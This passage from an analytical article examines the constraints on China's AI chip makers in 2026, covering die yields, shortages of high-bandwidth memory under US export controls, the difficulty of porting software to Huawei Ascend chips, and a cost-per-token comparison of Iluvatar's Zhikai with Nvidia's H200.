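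Yield is the share of dies that work. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* cites a Bloomberg figure of 20% for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 690, so Cambricon pays for five dies to get one it can sell. Raising the yield to 40% would double its output from the same number of wafers.

Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

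yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI's example is a 137 mm² phone processor with a 70% yield, which implies 0.0026 defects per mm². The table applies that rate to the approximate die sizes of Huawei's two Ascend generations, which both have two processor dies per chip. The last row uses Cambricon's reported yield instead.

| Die size | Dies on a 300 mm wafer | Yield | Working dies | Chips per wafer |
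|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |
| 400 mm² at Cambricon's yield | 143 | 20% | 28 | 14 |

Making the dies 40% smaller gives Huawei more than three times as many chips from each wafer, which is probably why it did so.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both versions in 2026 and assumes that one chip in five fails during packaging. Huawei would need about 4,500 wafers a month at 25 chips per wafer, or 8,000 at 14, both well below Nikkei's 20,000. Wafer supply is therefore unlikely to be Huawei's tightest limit in 2026, though it may well be for a small designer that SMIC serves last.

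### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is the tighter limit for Huawei. Almost all of the world's supply comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In December 2024 the US government began requiring a licence to send HBM to China, including HBM made abroad with American technology. The rule applied to memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB a second per square millimetre, which included every kind of HBM then in production. It doesn't separately restrict memory already packaged with a processor, so an Nvidia chip that is legal to export can still contain HBM.

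Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million 16 GB memory stacks before the rule took effect, and that 80% went to Huawei. An Ascend 910C needs eight of these stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stock to run out in 2026.

Since then, Chinese chipmakers have increasingly turned to the grey market, where HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. The September report from TrendForce shows the effect on chip prices:

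| Chip | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan in January | over 110,000 yuan |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan in January | over 80,000 yuan |
| Ascend 950DT | 20–50% increase in two months | over 250,000 yuan |
| Cambricon's Siyuan 690 | 20–30% increase in two months | not reported |

Iluvatar CoreX reportedly raised its prices by a similar percentage to Cambricon.

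At its new price of 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, the Ascend 950DT offers roughly half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the two chips would be equal on this measure.

ByteDance reportedly ordered 250,000 Huawei chips at about 120,000 yuan each. That is twice the January price of a 950PR but not far above that of a 910C, so the order may have been for 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had enough memory to make about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, so an order of that size was possible.

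China's main hope for a domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, its largest memory maker. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that by October 2025 CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, an older generation. Analysts put CXMT three to four years behind the leaders. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (January 2026) reported that technical problems and pressure to use Chinese equipment were delaying mass production.

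CXMT has since begun making the more advanced HBM3E in small quantities and plans to expand production in 2027. OODA Loop's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips* adds that Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing the memory with their processors.

The other designers will have to share what Huawei leaves. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, plus everything from XMC, a smaller company that makes a tenth as much. It estimates that this is enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each. On the same assumptions, the remaining quarter of CXMT's output would supply:

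240,000 × 0.25 ÷ (0.75 + 0.10) = about 71,000 chips with 96 GB each

Kunlunxin's P800 also has 96 GB of memory, and the company shipped 116,000 chips in 2025. The domestic HBM left for Cambricon, Kunlunxin, T-Head and the rest would therefore not have covered even Kunlunxin's needs. These companies must be using old stock, grey-market supplies or other kinds of memory.

### Inference chips with ordinary memory

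Huawei's 950PR is the clearest case of a chip designed around the shortage. Huawei describes the chip's memory, HiBL 1.0, as a type of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. Chinese companies can get LPDDR much more easily than HBM. Ahmad and Wagner found LPDDR from both Samsung and CXMT in Huawei's latest phones.

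The next table compares the 950PR with the 910C on the earlier 20-billion-parameter model to show the effect of slower memory. For decode, the memory is filled with conversations of 4,000 tokens each. For prefill, arithmetic speed is the limit, and each token takes 40 billion operations. The 910C's speed, about 780 trillion operations a second, is derived from Epoch AI's production totals.

| Chip | September price | Maximum decode speed, all users | Price per token a second | Maximum prefill speed | Price per token a second |
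|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 110,000 yuan | 5,000 tokens a second | 22 yuan | 19,500 tokens a second | 5.6 yuan |
| Ascend 950PR | 80,000 yuan | 2,500 tokens a second | 32 yuan | 25,000 tokens a second | 3.2 yuan |

The 950PR is the cheaper chip for processing prompts (prefill) but the more expensive one for generating answers (decode). It would give each of its 200 users only about 12 tokens a second, which is tolerable for chat but slow for a model that reasons at length. An operator can avoid much of this by running prefill on 950PRs and decode on chips with HBM, but it still needs some HBM.

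Nvidia also uses ordinary memory, so it isn't just a Chinese stopgap. Its RTX Pro 6000 uses graphics memory and has similar speed and bandwidth to the 950PR. Kunlunxin's second-generation chip had no interposer, so it must also have done without HBM.

### CUDA and moving a model to another chip

CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its GPUs, includes a language, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chip, and large libraries of ready-made calculations. Developers have improved these for almost twenty years.

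Most engineers who work on models never write CUDA code. They describe the model in PyTorch, which calls a small program, or kernel, for each calculation. On another make of chip, the PyTorch description can stay mostly the same, but every kernel it calls needs an equivalent, and someone has to write any that are missing. Engineers also have to replace the software that moves data between chips and adjust the size of each piece of work to the new chip's memory.

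Like Iluvatar CoreX, Kunlunxin has kept its software compatible with Nvidia's, according to Caixin Global's digest. Huawei's older Ascend chips required a different style of programming, but Epoch AI says the 950 adds hardware support for the style CUDA uses. That should make it easier to adapt code written for Nvidia chips, but engineers will still have to tune it.

Software tuning can matter as much as the choice of chip. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per GPU with one inference program and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user. Software alone could therefore determine whether a Chinese chip with half the theoretical performance of its Nvidia rival outperforms it in practice.

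### Measured performance on Ascend

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes in detail what the move involves. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two jobs on a server with 16 Huawei Ascend 910s, each with 64 GB of memory. In the first, a compressed version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the answers of twenty other language models. In the second, a version of the same model with added vision answered questions about images. Both jobs used Huawei's CANN software and vLLM-Ascend, an adaptation of a popular open-source inference program.

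Neither job ran at first. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend and switch off several features that normally speed up inference but here caused crashes or wrong results. When the model was split into two stages, one fault corrupted the data passing between them without triggering an error message.

The chips also failed intermittently under sustained load. Yu set up a separate program to check the server every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary.

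Total output in the grading job peaked with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six streams, dozens of requests were waiting and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. A stream evidently carried more than one request, so the 16 chips could serve more than four people at once, but the server couldn't benefit from the large batches that make inference cheap.

Both jobs eventually worked. The vision model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, which was at least as high as its score in its original software. Yu concludes that the total cost comes mainly from engineering work rather than hardware.

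The study did not include an Nvidia server for comparison, and Yu deliberately tested difficult models on a single version of the software. A simpler model might have run with few changes. Huawei's own result with a DeepSeek model, 2,400 tokens a second per chip, is at the other extreme. ByteDance has far more engineers than Yu but knows Ascend less well than Huawei does, so its results would probably fall between Yu's and Huawei's.

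Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Training is harder than inference, but the episode shows that some problems are too deep in the software for a customer to work around.

No comparable outside study of Cambricon or Kunlunxin chips appears to exist. Iluvatar CoreX has only its own benchmarks and one outside test with little documentation.

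### Supporting several makes at once

Many of the faults Yu found came from combinations of features that each worked on their own, which makes supporting several makes of chip laborious. An inference program with five optional features, each on or off, has 2⁵, or 32, combinations to test on one chip and 96 on three. A new model or a software update can break any of them, and a fix for Ascend won't help on a Cambricon chip.

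ByteDance can reduce the work by giving each make of chip a narrow job. If Zhikai chips run only two or three small chat models, engineers can test a few settings thoroughly and skip the others. Yu recommends a similar approach, and also recommends comparing the new chip's results with those of a trusted system, layer by layer.

Epoch AI thinks large customers help suppliers in the longer term by finding faults that the chipmaker can then fix for all its customers. An order from ByteDance could help Iluvatar CoreX in this way.

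### The chips compared

The table lists the main specifications and the most recent prices. Nvidia's specifications are the ones it published. The Cambricon and Kunlunxin prices are averages across each company's sales, so they are only a rough guide to the price of a particular chip.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Maker of the processor | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
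| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 (16-bit) | 128 GB HBM | 3.2 TB/s | TSMC, at least in part | over 110,000 yuan |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit) | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 1.6 TB/s | SMIC | over 80,000 yuan |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 96 or 144 GB HBM | 4 TB/s | SMIC | over 250,000 yuan |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | no reliable figure | no reliable figure | no reliable figure | SMIC (estimate) | about 55,000 yuan |
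| Iluvatar CoreX Zhikai Gen 1 | 384 (8-bit) | 32 GB, type unconfirmed | 0.8 TB/s | not confirmed | about 12,000 yuan |
| Kunlunxin P800 | 345 (16-bit) | 96 GB HBM | not public | probably Samsung | about 30,000 yuan |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 96 GB HBM | 4 TB/s | TSMC | no recent price |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 141 GB HBM | 4.8 TB/s | TSMC | 437,350 yuan |

The Zhikai price is a broker's estimate. Iluvatar sold 9,500 Zhikai chips in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global's digest. The series brought in 87 million yuan in that period, so the average price was only about 9,200 yuan. Newer versions and price increases in 2026 have probably pushed the average well above that.

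### Cost per token: Zhikai and H200

Wang Zhan, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker Sunrise, told Lv and Chen that the competition is now to offer the lowest cost per token, and that domestic inference chips do well in some uses. Wang sells such chips, but comparing a first-generation Zhikai with an H200 gives a rough test of the claim.

Both chips run the same 20-billion-parameter model, with as many 4,000-token conversations as fit in memory. The Zhikai holds 22, which limits it to 550 tokens a second. The H200 holds 225:

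225 conversations × 34 steps a second = about 7,700 tokens a second

One H200 therefore does the work of 14 Zhikai chips. Based on bandwidth alone, the figure would be six, but the Zhikai has so little memory that it can serve only a few users at a time, so it spends most of each step reading the model's parameters.

The other assumptions are:

- Each chip lasts three years and averages 30% of its upper limit, including idle time.
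- Electricity costs 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour.
- The H200 draws 700 watts and the Zhikai 150 (a guess), and servers and cooling double both.
- Server purchases, buildings and engineers cost nothing.

On these assumptions, a Zhikai produces about 15.6 billion tokens in three years and uses about 3,900 yuan of electricity:

(12,000 + 3,900) yuan ÷ 15,600 million tokens = 1.02 yuan per million tokens

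The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Chip and assumption | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Zhikai at 12,000 yuan | 1.02 yuan |
| Zhikai at 15,000 yuan, after a 25% price rise | 1.21 yuan |
| Zhikai at 12,000 yuan, averaging 15% of its limit | 2.04 yuan |
| H200 at the October 2026 price | 2.09 yuan |
| H200 at a third of that price | 0.76 yuan |

At October's prices, the Zhikai costs half as much per token as the H200. That advantage would disappear if weaker software halved the Zhikai's output, or if H200 prices returned to their level of a year earlier.

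A team of 100 engineers, at about 71 million yuan a year, would add 0.27 yuan per million tokens to the Zhikai's cost over three years if ByteDance bought 50,000 chips, and 0.14 yuan if it bought 100,000. Fourteen cards also need more server space than one. The Zhikai would do even worse with a larger model, because ByteDance would have to split the model across several cards and wait for them to exchange data.
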